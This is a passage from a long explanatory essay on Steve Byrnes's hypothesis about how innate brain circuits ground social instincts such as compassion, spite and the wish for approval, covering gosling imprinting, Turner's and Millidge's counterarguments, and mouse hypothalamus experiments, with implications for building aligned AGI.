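2. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, the detector supplies the teaching signal. Whenever it fires, the predictor adjusts its weights so that whatever the gosling is looking at produces a high output.
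3. When this critical period ends, the Steering Subsystem stops the training for good. The error signal is zero from then on, whatever happens, so the weights stay as they are.
4. The predictor now responds strongly to the particular thing that the gosling saw during those three hours, and weakly to other things.
5. The Steering Subsystem turns the predictor's output into a reward, so the gosling learns to stay close to its mother and keep her in view. It can also find the idea of getting back to her rewarding, and so plan to do it.

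The crude detector responds even to boots, so it cannot distinguish the gosling's mother from another goose. The trained predictor can, because it draws on everything the gosling has learned to see. The genome can therefore specify an attachment to one individual without containing any description of her. This works because, during the three hours when the detector has to be right, a large object near the newly hatched gosling is nearly always its mother.

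Research on chicks supports part of this account. In the 1980s Gabriel Horn and colleagues damaged a small area of the chick forebrain and found that the chicks largely lost their preference for a red box they had been trained on. Chicks trained on a stuffed hen were much less affected, apparently because chicks also have an unlearned attraction to hen-like shapes. This suggests that the crude innate preference and the learned one depend on different parts of the brain, but it doesn't show that one trains the other in the way Byrnes describes.

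Freezing the predictor could also cause trouble. If the gosling's visual patterns keep changing as it learns, the old weights will gradually stop picking out its mother. The predictor could keep training itself whenever it was nearly certain, but then it might drift until it responded to noise. Byrnes isn't sure that the patterns change enough to matter, and suggests that an older goose may switch to another mechanism, such as a preference for familiar geese. An AGI that learned quickly might change its concepts far more than a goose does.

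### From strangers to Rita

Many small children are happy with adults they know but frightened when a stranger picks them up. Byrnes offers a possible explanation, again as an exercise. Suppose the brainstem can detect from sight, sound and smell that some adult is close by, and that its default response is fear. When the child first meets a stranger, the child's short-term predictors make no prediction, so the child is scared and the predictors learn to predict fear. If the stranger stays, nothing bad happens and a new toy appears, the fear wears off and the predictors learn to predict play. The next time this adult arrives, the brainstem again detects an adult, but it uses the predictors' output instead of its default, and the child stays calm. The innate circuit now responds differently to this adult than to a stranger, although all it detects in either case is that an adult is nearby.

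Both exercises rely on something that a crude sensory detector can pick up, such as a large moving object or a nearby adult. "She thinks I am stupid" has no comparable sensory cue. Rita may express it with a smile, in an email, or by asking everyone's opinion but his. "Good question" can be a compliment or an insult, depending on who says it. A detector for angry voices could train a predictor, but mostly to expect anger. The detector would miss polite contempt and respond to angry shouting at football matches.

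An insult also concerns someone else's opinion of the listener. Byrnes might have enjoyed the same remark if Rita had made it about a rival. A predictor would therefore need a teaching signal that depended on what Rita felt and about whom. In his 2024 essay, Byrnes proposes that this signal comes from the listener's own brain, which briefly echoes what the other person seems to be feeling.

### Turner's argument

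In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (July 2022), Alex Turner, one of the two main developers of shard theory, starts from Byrnes's problem and reaches a more radical conclusion. He imagines building an AI that values trees. The AI will probably learn a concept of trees, but before it has been trained, nobody can write a program that will find that concept and count the trees the AI thinks exist. Turner argues that the genome likewise can't locate a person's concept of death in advance, so it can't specify a circuit that fires exactly when someone is thinking about death. He says the same about circuits for detecting thoughts of one's family, of being scammed or of another person's higher status. He accepts that the genome could specify a detector for cute faces, because the detector could connect to the cells that carry signals out of the eye, whose position the genome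 can predict.

He considers whether concepts might form in predictable places, with edges represented in one area, shapes in the next and people somewhere beyond. He replies that the brain of someone born blind develops very differently. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would connect to the wrong place in that brain, yet people born blind care about others. So either no such circuit exists, or it isn't an important reason why people care.

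This reply may be less conclusive than Turner thinks. In 2020 N. Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues asked people who had been blind from birth to feel models of faces and other objects. Touching the faces activated roughly the same part of the cortex that responds to faces in sighted people. Some categories may therefore have a fairly predictable place in the cortex even without vision, though a region that responds to faces is much less specific than a location for the thought "she thinks I am stupid".

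Turner at first thought there was less than a 4 per cent chance that evolution had found some other way to build a detector for thoughts about people. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he thought there was about an 8 per cent chance that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of thought. In August 2022 he lowered this to 3 per cent, partly because of Daniel Lehrman's criticism of theories of instinct in the 1950s. Lehrman pointed to evidence that a chick's pecking, a standard example of an innate behaviour, develops from movements it makes inside the egg.

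In the discussion of Turner's essay, one reader objected that the genome could define a concept by examples. It might store a few rough images of trees, which could be used once the brain had developed to find the neuron that responded to them most strongly. Another argued that animals had circuits for regulating the body long before they had a cortex, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body. On this account, merely thinking of a dangerous-looking man with a weapon activates the old fear circuits, so the genome has access to that thought. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked how anyone knew that such access extended to abstract concepts. On imprinting, he replied that it depends on what the animal can directly see, so it does not involve inaccessible information. He wanted someone to name a signal that could reliably identify the thought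 "someone is cheating me".

Byrnes gave Turner feedback on the essay, and the two agree about the obstacle but differ over how often evolution got around it. Turner's argument is strong against any circuit that depends on where the cortex stores a concept, but much weaker against a short-term predictor, which doesn't depend on that and ends up very close to a detector for thoughts about spiders. Turner might call this an indirect method, and he does accept that the genome influences values indirectly. The main question is whether a usable teaching signal exists for thoughts about status, betrayal or a friend's pain. Byrnes thinks there is one for most social instincts, while Turner holds to shard theory's answer that simpler rewards are enough.

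*The heritability of human values*, an essay from the same year, criticises shard theory using evidence from behaviour genetics. Turner replies to this kind of criticism that mathematical skill also seems heritable, though our ancestors had little need for it and the genome presumably contains no circuit for detecting mathematics. Genes could affect values or mathematical skill by changing how well some brain region learns, so heritability can't show whether the genome has access to a concept.

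Turner also considers three possibilities that matter for AI. Evolution may have solved the problem in a way that AI builders can copy, solved it in a way they can't, or hardly solved it at all because the genome doesn't refer to such concepts. He favours the third and thinks it would be very good to know if it's true, since builders might then shape an AI's values without locating its concepts. If he is right, neuroscientists wouldn't need to look for an elaborate circuit behind each social instinct, but they would still have to find the simple rewards that lead to compassion.

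### Sutskever on smell and reputation

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, raised the same puzzle on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He called it "really mysterious how evolution encodes high-level desires". A desire for good-smelling food is easy to understand, he said, because the genome can connect a smell sensor to the dopamine neurons. But people also care about their standing with others, which no sensor detects, so a large part of the brain has to work it out. He feels strongly that these desires are innate, and this puzzles him more because he thinks they evolved recently and quickly.

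Sutskever then offered a speculation and rejected it. Brain regions are in mostly the same places in different people, so perhaps evolution picked out a location in the cortex and made people care about whatever happened there. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that in people born blind, other senses take over the visual areas. Sutskever agreed and added what he considered a stronger counterargument. Some children have had half their brain removed, and the functions of the missing half move to the other side, so the locations can't be fixed. (In practice these patients usually lose some of their vision and the fine control of one hand, so not everything moves.)

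This counts against fixed locations in the cortex, but not against short-term predictors. The operation leaves the hypothalamus and brainstem in place, along with one amygdala and one striatum, where Byrnes thinks most of the predictors are. The predictors could keep their connections to the innate circuits and learn to use the rearranged cortex. However, a child who had simply learned to want approval could also still want it after the operation, so we can't tell from these patients which explanation is right.

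Sutskever said he didn't know of a good hypothesis. Byrnes had published his a year earlier, and it would make the speed less surprising, because on his account human social instincts are built largely from parts he thinks other animals also have, such as innate ways of detecting members of their own species. That is a point in its favour, but Sutskever's remarks are evidence only that an accomplished AI researcher thinks the problem is real and hasn't solved it.

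### If the cortex starts with concepts

The most serious objection is that the grounding problem arises only if the brain learns its concepts from scratch. If people are born with a concept of another person's opinion, and it is always in the same place in the brain, the genome can wire it to the hypothalamus much as it wires the taste of sugar. Byrnes acknowledges that someone could reverse his argument and conclude that learning from scratch must be false because nobody can solve the grounding problem.

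Many scientists reject Byrnes's view. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* lists supporters and opponents, though Byrnes calls the list a caricature. It names most evolutionary psychologists as opponents, including Cosmides, Tooby and Pinker, who makes his case in chapter 5 of *The Blank Slate*. Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thinking as a kind of probabilistic computer program also disagree with Byrnes, as do people who speak of "evolutionary pretraining" and compare a newborn's cortex to a network already trained on other tasks. Jeff Hawkins, Dileep George and probably many neuroscientists who work with artificial neural networks, such as Randall O'Reilly, agree with him. Byrnes says the closest match to his own view is *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017) by George Ellis and Mark Solms, which divides the brain into hard-wired and soft-wired parts.

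Both sides agree that the brain changes with experience. Byrnes points out that this doesn't settle their dispute, because nearly every computer program stores data that changes as it runs. A video game keeps track of the player's health without learning the way a neural network does. An innate module for recognising cheats could likewise keep a record of who had cheated.

Cosmides and Tooby have argued for such a module. In one logic puzzle, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule has been broken. Usually about a quarter or fewer get it right. When the rule is a social bargain, such as one about what people must do in return for a benefit, about three-quarters do. Cosmides and Tooby attribute this difference to an innate ability to look for cheats. Other psychologists think that people learn how permissions and obligations work, or that the wording makes it clearer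 which cards matter. The results show that adults are good at spotting cheats, but they don't show where the ability comes from.

Tenenbaum and his colleagues emphasise that children learn from very little evidence. Babies only a few months old seem to expect solid objects not to pass through one another and people to have goals, which is easier to explain if they start with some idea of objects and agents. But, as with the experiments on newborns, learning or the brainstem might explain these expectations.

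Experiments that control what an animal sees are more informative. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without ever seeing a face, by people in welding masks, didn't develop the usual face-selective areas, though they did develop areas that respond to hands. This fits better with a cortex that learns from what the animal looks at, within a layout that the genome partly determines, than with one that has a finished concept of faces at birth. Reading provides similar evidence. A small area on the left side of the brain responds to written words in readers of many languages, yet writing is only about 5,000 years old. A concept can therefore end up in a predictable place in the brain even though evolution didn't put it there.

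A consistent location in the brain doesn't show that a concept's contents are innate, which weakens one argument for innate concepts. But it also weakens the claim that the genome could never specify where to find a learned concept. If learning reliably put the contents in roughly the same place, the genome wouldn't need to encode them. However, most of the evidence concerns faces, words and objects, and nobody has found a spot in the cortex that is active when, and only when, someone believes that another person looks down on them.

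If an innate concept of this kind exists, premise 6 becomes much weaker. Byrnes would still need everything he has learned about Rita and politics to understand her remark, but his conclusion, that someone thinks badly of him, would appear in a place that the genome could wire to an innate reaction. Neuroscientists could then look for a connection between two fixed points. Some of the difficulty might remain, since people also react to things that no ancestor could have had a concept for, such as being removed from a group chat. Turner notes that concepts can be inaccessible to the genome even if the cortex doesn't learn entirely from scratch.

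This discovery would be more useful to neuroscientists than to AGI builders. The builders' learning system would probably start from random values, as artificial networks usually do, so they would face the grounding problem even if the brain did not. They could inspect the system after training, which the genome can't do, but they would still have to find the right concepts and track them as the system learned. If human kindness depends on innate concepts as well as innate drives, builders who wanted to copy it would have to reproduce both. Even a perfect copy of the hypothalamus would be of little use if it relied on signals from a concept that their system lacked.

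## A proposed circuit for compassion, spite and the wish for approval

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes tries to identify the signal that would let the brainstem react to an insult. He builds it from four ingredients, then uses it to explain compassion, spite and the wish to be liked. He thinks a full answer would look like pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, and would fit everyday behaviour, evolution and what neurons can do. His hypothesis is a first attempt at one.

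### Detecting another person

The first ingredient is a set of crude detectors in the brainstem that respond to members of one's own species, or conspecifics. In humans they would pick up faces, voices and the way people walk. Byrnes is confident that nearly all animals have them, because nearly all animals treat their own kind differently from everything else, for example when they mate, fight rivals or huddle together. He thinks the detectors all switch on a single signal in the Steering Subsystem, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. For humans we can call it the person flag. Byrnes doesn't know where it is, but his best guess is one of the small groups of cells in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, many of which play a part in social behaviour.

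By themselves, the detectors would respond only to people who are present. The second ingredient, a short-term predictor, learns which thoughts accompany the person flag and can then switch the flag on when someone thinks about an absent friend.

In *Social drives 1* (November 2025), Byrnes explains why the predictor has to act before the brain calculates the reward. Suppose someone sees a big spider and shuts their eyes. If only the sight of a spider brought a negative reward, the thought of the unseen spider might feel bad for a while by association. But no negative reward would follow, so the person would soon learn that shutting their eyes solves the problem. If the predictor can set off the innate reaction, the thought of the spider keeps bringing real negative rewards, and the fear lasts. In the same way, thought alone can bring a positive reward, as when someone realises an hour later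 that a confusing remark was a compliment.

The third ingredient is the brainstem's control over attention and the speed of learning. When a person looks carefully at a swamp, activity in the visual areas of the cortex has to match the input from the eyes. When the person imagines a dress instead, it doesn't have to. Byrnes suggests that the brain lets some predictors learn only in the first state but uses their output in both. A predictor can therefore learn from one kind of situation and then respond to another, where nothing corrects it, and the rest of the hypothesis depends on this.

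It also depends on shifts of attention that last a fraction of a second. People don't seem to experience these shifts, but Byrnes warns against relying on that impression, because "change blindness" experiments show that people can miss large changes right in front of them.

### Echoing a feeling

The cortex models the person's own body as well as the outside world. Its models of the body normally have to agree with signals from inside the body, such as pain, warmth and a racing heart. Byrnes's fourth ingredient briefly lifts this constraint. He proposes that when the person flag comes on, the brainstem momentarily withdraws attention from these signals, and the models of feelings then settle on whatever fits the rest of the current thought. Because the detectors have just turned that thought toward another person, any feeling that becomes active is one the cortex associates with that person.

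Byrnes gives the example of a conversation with a tyrannical boss named Zoe. He imagines two short-term predictors of physiological arousal, meaning how alert and keyed up the body is.

One predictor takes what the employee sees as input and learns only while he is paying attention to that input. Talking to Zoe is stressful, so the predictor learns to predict the employee's *own* arousal whenever she walks up.

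The other predictor uses the cortex's models of feelings and learns only while the employee is paying attention to his own body. It learns that the conscious feeling of arousal goes with actual arousal. But when the person flag is on and Zoe looks stressed, the active model of arousal is about her, so the predictor's output tracks how she seems to feel. The Steering Subsystem receives the two predictors' outputs on separate lines, and the person flag indicates that the second output is about somebody else.

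Byrnes calls this second output a transient empathetic simulation. It is fast and involuntary, like recognising a chair. He concedes that the name may overstate it, since the employee doesn't have to take Zoe's perspective or feel her stress. The simulation could come before either pity or gloating, so it isn't itself kindness. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* he suggests that ordinary empathy happens when the simulation is strong enough and lasts long enough for a person's own feelings to start matching it.

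On this account, innate circuits can respond to what another person seems to be feeling, but not directly to what that person sees or believes. The Steering Subsystem has no concept of a saxophone, so it can't use the information that Zoe is looking at one. But it has its own signals for things like pain and arousal. Rita's remark about politics would therefore hurt because of the contempt she seems to feel, not because of her opinion as such.

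Byrnes's evidence for these echoes is mostly introspective. He notices that he feels proudest at the exact moment he imagines a friend being impressed, and he points to the saying "I can't wait to see the look on his face when…". He also argues for them on the grounds that he can't think of any other way to build most social instincts. The strength of that argument depends on how accurate his picture of the brain is and how thoroughly he has searched for alternatives, and other researchers have proposed some.

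### From an echo to compassion or spite

If the person flag is on and the relevant predictor indicates pleasure or displeasure, then someone else seems to be pleased or displeased. Byrnes thinks the Steering Subsystem combines this with a setting that runs from friend to enemy and with a brief jump in one's own arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. For example, someone may feel equally friendly toward a neighbour and a boss but react much more strongly to the boss's mood.

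Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram and doesn't give an equation. The following formula is an illustration, not his, and all the numbers are invented:

reward = arousal × friend setting × perceived pleasure

Let arousal run from 0 to 1, and let the other two run from −1 to 1, with pain counting as negative pleasure. Suppose a friend breaks her wrist. With arousal at 0.8, the friend setting at 0.5 and perceived pleasure at −0.9, the reward is

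0.8 × 0.5 × (−0.9) = −0.36.

The sight of her pain is unpleasant, so anything that ends it becomes attractive. If a rival breaks his wrist and the friend setting is −0.5, the reward is

0.8 × (−0.5) × (−0.9) = +0.36.

The same echo of pain now feels good. If the rival wins a prize instead and perceived pleasure is 0.9, the reward drops to −0.36, which is spite. If the injured person is a pleasant stranger who attracts little attention, with arousal at 0.1, the reward is only −0.045.

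The real circuit would be messier. Byrnes suspects that very high arousal feels bad by itself, in which case the quantities don't simply multiply. He also thinks the friend setting is probably two groups of cells that suppress each other, as the cells for hunger and fullness do. Hunger cells raise tolerance for pain as well as making food attractive, and moving from friend to enemy could similarly have effects beyond flipping the sign of the reward.

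If the two groups suppress each other, a person can't feel friendship and enmity toward someone at the same instant. A reader objected that people admire rivals and sometimes pity wounded enemies. Byrnes replied that the setting can flip within a second or two as attention moves from one aspect of a person to another. His example was a sentence that condemns Genghis Khan for his killings but ends by admitting that he was a talented leader.

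### Why people would want to be liked

Compassion for Ahmed means wanting him to feel pleasure, while wanting his approval means wanting him to feel pleasure *when he thinks about you*. Byrnes argues that wanting approval doesn't require another circuit to detect what Ahmed is thinking about, because of when the first circuit tends to fire.

He thinks the human brainstem has a detector for eye contact. When Zoe looks at someone, their detector switches on their person flag and raises their arousal. Because Zoe has just turned her attention to them, whatever she seems to be feeling is probably about them. If she looks pleased, they get a large reward just after thinking that she is pleased with them. The same thing happens when she turns to face them or says "hey". After many such rewards, they want Zoe to think well of them, although the circuit responds only to her apparent pleasure. Other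 animals could plausibly have a detector for being looked at too, since a mouse that a fox has noticed should stop hiding and run.

The role of arousal would explain why some people's approval matters much more than others'. Byrnes says his nine-year-old craves admiration from his parents but hardly cared when a four-year-old idolised him. Byrnes used to think people want approval mainly from those they admire, but he now thinks they want it from people with whom a lot seems to be at stake, such as a boss they only mildly like. In June 2026 he added a note to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an earlier essay on the subject, saying that very little in it was still worth reading.

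Compassionate people don't seem to be the ones who most want approval, though we might expect them to be if one circuit produces both motives. Byrnes answers that people differ in what sets the circuit off. He imagines a woman named Phoebe who hardly reacts to a voice in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact. Her circuit fires mostly when people are thinking about her, so she learns to want approval more than she learns compassion. He suggests that many autistic people have the opposite pattern, reacting strongly to someone at the edge of their vision but finding eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. They would then have a fairly typical amount of compassion and a weaker wish to be liked.

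Low arousal could also explain why some people seem to lack both compassion and the wish for approval. In a comment on *Social drives 2*, also from November 2025, Byrnes attributes the kind of sociopathy familiar from popular culture to unusually low physiological arousal. In the formula above, arousal close to zero makes every reward close to zero, so both motives would weaken. This fits psychopaths who seem not to care about being liked, but not any who crave admiration.

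### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

In 2025 Byrnes sorted the circuit's rewards into four kinds, by whether the other person feels like a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

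In Byrnes's proposal, a single circuit produces all four kinds of reward. He thinks the occasions on which it rewards somebody over a lifetime would fall into these rough clusters if we could list them all. Schadenfreude Reward makes people want their enemies to suffer, and Provocation Reward makes them want to pick fights with those enemies. Byrnes thinks the other two matter more for AI alignment.

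Sympathy Reward makes people want their friends to be happy. Byrnes thinks it also underlies much of morality, because when people consider a principle such as "prevent suffering", they are partly noticing whether the thought feels good.

But it doesn't always lead to kindness. A friend's pain feels unpleasant, and a person can stop that feeling by helping or by looking away. They can also come to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as not really a person, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people sometimes don't look away. He thinks Approval Reward is part of the explanation, because people enjoy imagining themselves as someone others would admire for their compassion.

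The two rewards can also conflict. Sympathy Reward alone would favour slipping a harmless happiness drug into an unhappy friend's drink. Approval Reward counts against it, presumably because the friend would be furious to find out. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually outweighs Sympathy Reward in such cases.

Approval Reward also gives people a reason to follow norms, since those who approve of honesty will approve of honest people. One reader pointed out that this doesn't explain why people *punish* those who break norms. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty, so the wish for approval doesn't explain how the custom started.

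Byrnes replied with a two-stage story. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will order only one. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice begins to see her as an enemy and gets angry. Everyone learns from scenes like this that being angry at someone usually means disliking what they are doing. Later, Carol can get angry at a liar to show Doris, whom she admires, how much she values honesty. The story is plausible, but its first stage depends on a mechanism for updating the friend setting, which Byrnes says he hasn't worked out in detail.

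Another difficulty is that people feel guilty about things they are sure nobody will discover. Byrnes thinks a person can consciously believe this and still react as if discovery were possible. In 2022 he used envy as an example of a social instinct, but he now thinks it is ordinary frustration at wanting something one can't have. On this view, envy becomes social only because another person's juice box, for example, is a reminder of the juice.

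### Confidence and tests

Byrnes says he is less confident in the later parts of the hypothesis. He considers the division into two subsystems, the innate detectors and the short-term predictors "rock-solid", though many scientists reject the view of the cortex they rest on. He feels "pretty good" about the roles of attention and learning rate and about reading out other people's feelings. He calls the compassion and spite circuit much more speculative, and "oversimplified at best". In the 2026 preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he still calls the hypothesis a sketch.

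The most direct test he proposes is to find one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, trace where its signals go, and study each destination as a candidate for the person flag. A complete map of the connections in a mouse brain would help, and he thinks researchers could produce one within years. Researchers could also look for the friend and enemy cells. As far as he knows, nobody has identified them, and he guesses that they are among the hundreds of unstudied small cell groups in the hypothalamus.

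He also predicts that people with naturally low arousal, such as extraverts and thrill-seekers, care more about status relative to compassion than other people do, though he says the prediction is weak and he hasn't checked it.

Psychological experiments seem less promising to Byrnes. A reader suggested measuring people's cheek and brow muscles while prompting them to admire and then condemn the same person, to see whether the two reactions ever overlap. Byrnes replied that nobody would know what a participant was really thinking, and that two expressions in quick succession could look simultaneous. The reader also predicted that stage fright would depend on the audience's gaze. Byrnes said he could explain a correlation in either direction, since eye contact might cause the fear or frightened people might avoid eye contact.

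Byrnes is right that these experiments are hard to interpret, but the same flexibility weakens his hypothesis. It includes adjustable levels of arousal, a friend setting that can flip in a second and different triggers for different people, so it can fit nearly any pattern of behaviour after the fact. The reader complained that Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to the model as he answered. Byrnes said he was very aware of the danger of making up stories to fit the facts, and that much of his answer was low-confidence brainstorming. The anatomical predictions are better tests because they could clearly fail. If no signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem responded both to the presence of another animal and to signs of what it was feeling, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

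Even if the circuit exists, it doesn't explain many social instincts. Byrnes thinks other circuits produce love, lust, loneliness, play and a general interest in other people. The hypothesis also doesn't explain submission, such as when a rat rolls onto its back because a stronger one threatens it. Byrnes does suggest that a parallel circuit could make other people's fear rewarding and so produce a desire for dominance. But as he drew it, that circuit might wrongly activate when a bully threatens a person and their friend and the friend submits, so he suggests switching it off whenever the person is also afraid.

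The most important gap is that the proposal doesn't fully explain what determines the friend setting, which controls whether a stranger's pain feels bad or good. Byrnes suggests that people start to feel like friends when they are present as good things happen, such as when someone feeds a hungry child. He thinks many other innate circuits probably affect the setting too, and in 2025 he said he was still "a bit hazy on the details".

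### Whether empathy comes free

Beren Millidge argues that the brain needs no special circuit to begin caring about others. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), he assumes, much as Byrnes does, that the cortex learns from scratch and that innate rewards are simple. The brain can't experience every situation, so it has to learn a reward model, which estimates how good a new situation will be from its resemblance to familiar ones. "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" share the concept of pain, so the brain represents them similarly. A reward model that has learned to treat the first as bad will tend to treat the second as bad too.

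Separate concepts for one's own pain and other people's would avoid this mistake, but Millidge points out that they would take at least twice as much storage and experience to learn. He says his theory is very similar to the older theory of a perception-action mechanism. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) describes this mechanism as one in which observing a person rapidly and unconsciously activates similar states in the observer. Millidge adds that evolution didn't have to design this mechanism.

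His theory predicts that empathy should be common among mammals and that people should feel more of it for those who resemble them, and he thinks both are true. He accepts that evolution later strengthened empathy in some situations and weakened it in others. He thinks psychopaths have an empathy circuit but abnormal reward models, which would also explain why many of them take risks and learn poorly from punishment.

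Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that further learning would correct the mistake. A child who likes tofu may expect to like feta because they look alike, but will form a separate opinion of feta after a bite or two. Likewise, someone who enjoys eating tofu soon learns that watching Ahmed eat it produces no taste and leaves them just as hungry.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose a linear predictor has three inputs, one for chocolate being eaten, one for oneself as the eater and one for somebody else. All the weights start at zero. Eating chocolate oneself brings a reward of 1, so the predictor learns a weight of ½ on "chocolate" and ½ on "oneself". When a friend eats some, the predictor adds the weights for "chocolate" and "somebody else" and gets ½ + 0 = ½, which is Millidge's spillover. But the friend's chocolate brings no reward, so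 the weights change again. With enough experience of both situations, they settle at ⅓ for "chocolate", ⅔ for "oneself" and −⅓ for "somebody else". The prediction is now 1 for one's own chocolate and 0 for the friend's, so the pleasure in the friend's chocolate has gone even though "chocolate" still has a positive weight.

Byrnes agrees that the overlap between concepts exists and lasts, and his own circuit may use it. His circuit differs in having a way to prevent the echo from being unlearned. The predictor that reads out other people's feelings learns only while a person attends to their own body, so its response to Zoe's stress isn't corrected. The friend setting then determines what kind of reward the echo produces.

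In the discussion under his essay, Millidge conceded a good deal of this. He thinks people lose a lot of empathy with age and experience. He suggested that where they keep it, another brain region might check whether the feeling belongs to a friend or an enemy and return a positive or negative reward accordingly. This is close to Byrnes's circuit, and Byrnes replied by asking how that region would do it. A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* proposed a compromise in which the *potential* for empathy arises by default and a small amount of extra circuitry could make it last.

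Much of the evidence fits both views. Millidge notes that rats will give up food if getting it shocks another rat, but Byrnes points out that rats could help one another simply because they find certain squeaks rewarding. Millidge also cites a study of Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab teenagers whose brains at first responded to pain in both groups, then suppressed the response to the other group's pain. This is what one would expect if empathy is automatic and people learn to inhibit it, but also if an automatic echo passes through a friend setting.

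A third possibility is that people learn to care about others because they usually benefit when others are happy. The commenter who proposed the compromise also argued that kindness is beneficial in almost every environment, so people never unlearn the habit. Byrnes doubts this, as he doubts that upbringing has lasting effects in general. He adds that teenagers are notorious for ignoring the feelings of parents they still depend on.

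Some experimental evidence supports the commenter. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, published in *Psychological Science*, reports four online experiments with 1,500 American adults. It proposes that people can learn to associate reward directly with another person's happiness, and not only with cues such as smiles. According to USC Dornsife, the college whose psychologists ran the study, participants came to care more about someone whose joy had become linked to their own rewards, and this continued after the rewards stopped. That is evidence against the idea that concern disappears as soon as it goes unrewarded. But the experiments were short compared with a childhood, and the adult participants presumably already had social instincts, so the result doesn't show that a purely selfish learner would develop lasting concern for anyone.

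An artificial learner could be a better test, because its designers would know that it had no social drives. They could give an agent purely selfish rewards, let it watch other agents gain and lose, and see whether any concern for the others survived long training. Millidge suggests using test situations to measure an AI's empathy during training. If Byrnes is right, those measurements would fall toward zero.

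If Millidge is right, an AGI could acquire some concern for people without anyone understanding the hypothalamus, as long as the AGI represented human feelings much as it represents its own states. Training on human text might help, though Millidge admits that a system that runs in a data centre, has no body and can copy itself may have little in common with us. Developers could also train the system directly to make its representations of itself and of others overlap, as some researchers have tried. Millidge presents the effect as a starting point for designers to strengthen, not as a full solution to alignment.

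If Byrnes is right, the overlap gives builders only a signal about what someone else is feeling. They would still have to stop the system from learning to ignore that signal, and they would need a rule that made people's suffering count as bad. Byrnes thinks the friend setting serves as that rule in the brain, and it is the part of the circuit he understands least.

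## What laboratory neuroscience knows so far

Nobody has found the cells that Byrnes's circuit for compassion and spite would need. But neuroscientists have found other small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that change how a mouse treats pups, rivals and companions. Their experiments are the best guide to how hard premise 6 is in practice.

### Parenting, fighting and company

Much of this work relies on optogenetics. Researchers give chosen neurons a gene that makes them respond to light, then switch them on through an optical fibre while the animal moves around.

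A male mouse that has never mated usually attacks pups. Around three weeks after he mates, when his own pups would be born, he stops attacking and starts to care for them. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) found that parenting activates neurons that produce galanin, a signalling molecule, in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. They used a toxin to kill many of these neurons. Of 14 males that lost more than half, only 2 cared for pups three weeks after mating, compared with 9 of 12 controls. Killing a similar share of another cell type in the same area had no effect on parenting.

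The researchers also used light to switch on the galanin neurons in males that had never mated. These males attacked pups in 18 of 19 trials without the light but in only 2 of 18 trials with it, when they often groomed the pups instead.

Another region, in the ventromedial hypothalamus, controls fighting. Male mice rarely attack females or castrated males, but 11 of 16 did within four or five seconds when Lin, Boyle and colleagues switched on cells in this region (*Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*, 2011). Six of eight also attacked an inflated glove if someone moved it. When the researchers silenced the cells, a quarter of the animals started no fights.

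The most recent of these experiments concerns the need for company. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) housed female mice alone for up to five days and then reunited each with a sister. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent in contact with its sister. An hour together satisfied the need built up over five days. One group of cells in the medial preoptic nucleus was active during isolation and quickly fell quiet when a companion arrived. A different group became active at the reunion.

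Switching on the isolation cells made mice that already had company seek more contact. Mice also avoided a chamber where light switched these cells on, which suggests that the activity is unpleasant. The need for company therefore seems to work rather like hunger, as we would expect of an innate drive.

All three findings fit Byrnes's general picture of the Steering Subsystem. But none of the experiments tested whether the cells respond to what another animal is feeling, which is the signal his account of compassion requires.

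### What the cells compute

These experiments show which cells matter for a behaviour. A programmer who wanted to copy the behaviour would also need to know what the cells compute and from which inputs. We can write the missing part as a function:

activity = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ; s)

Here x₁ to xₙ are signals from other parts of the brain, and s is the animal's state, such as whether it has recently become a father. Researchers who switch the cells on with light set the activity themselves, so they learn what the activity causes but not f, the function the brain uses to calculate it. Killing the cells shows that the animal needs their activity, but doesn't reveal f either.

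For parenting, the function could have many inputs. Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, found that the galanin neurons receive direct signals from more than 20 brain areas and send signals to about 20. The inputs that were active during parenting differed between mothers, fathers and females that had never mated. Even 20 inputs that could each only be on or off would have more than a million combinations. The real function is probably much simpler than a list of all these combinations, as Byrnes expects, but researchers still have to find it.

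Neuroscientists know something about one of the inputs to parenting behavior. Wu and colleagues studied male mice with a genetic defect in the vomeronasal organ, which detects chemical signals from other animals. Many of these males cared for pups without ever having mated. Apparently, males can parent before they mate, but a chemical signal from the pups normally leads them to attack instead.

Kohl and colleagues found that separate pools of galanin neurons affect separate parts of parenting behaviour. One pool promotes grooming. Another sends signals to the ventral tegmental area, where many of the brain's dopamine neurons are. Activating this second pathway made mice more willing to climb over a barrier to reach pups, but males that had never mated still attacked the pups once they got there. So a signal that makes an animal want to reach a pup doesn't necessarily make it care about the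 pup's welfare. An AGI built with a copy of that signal might seek people out without caring what happened to them.

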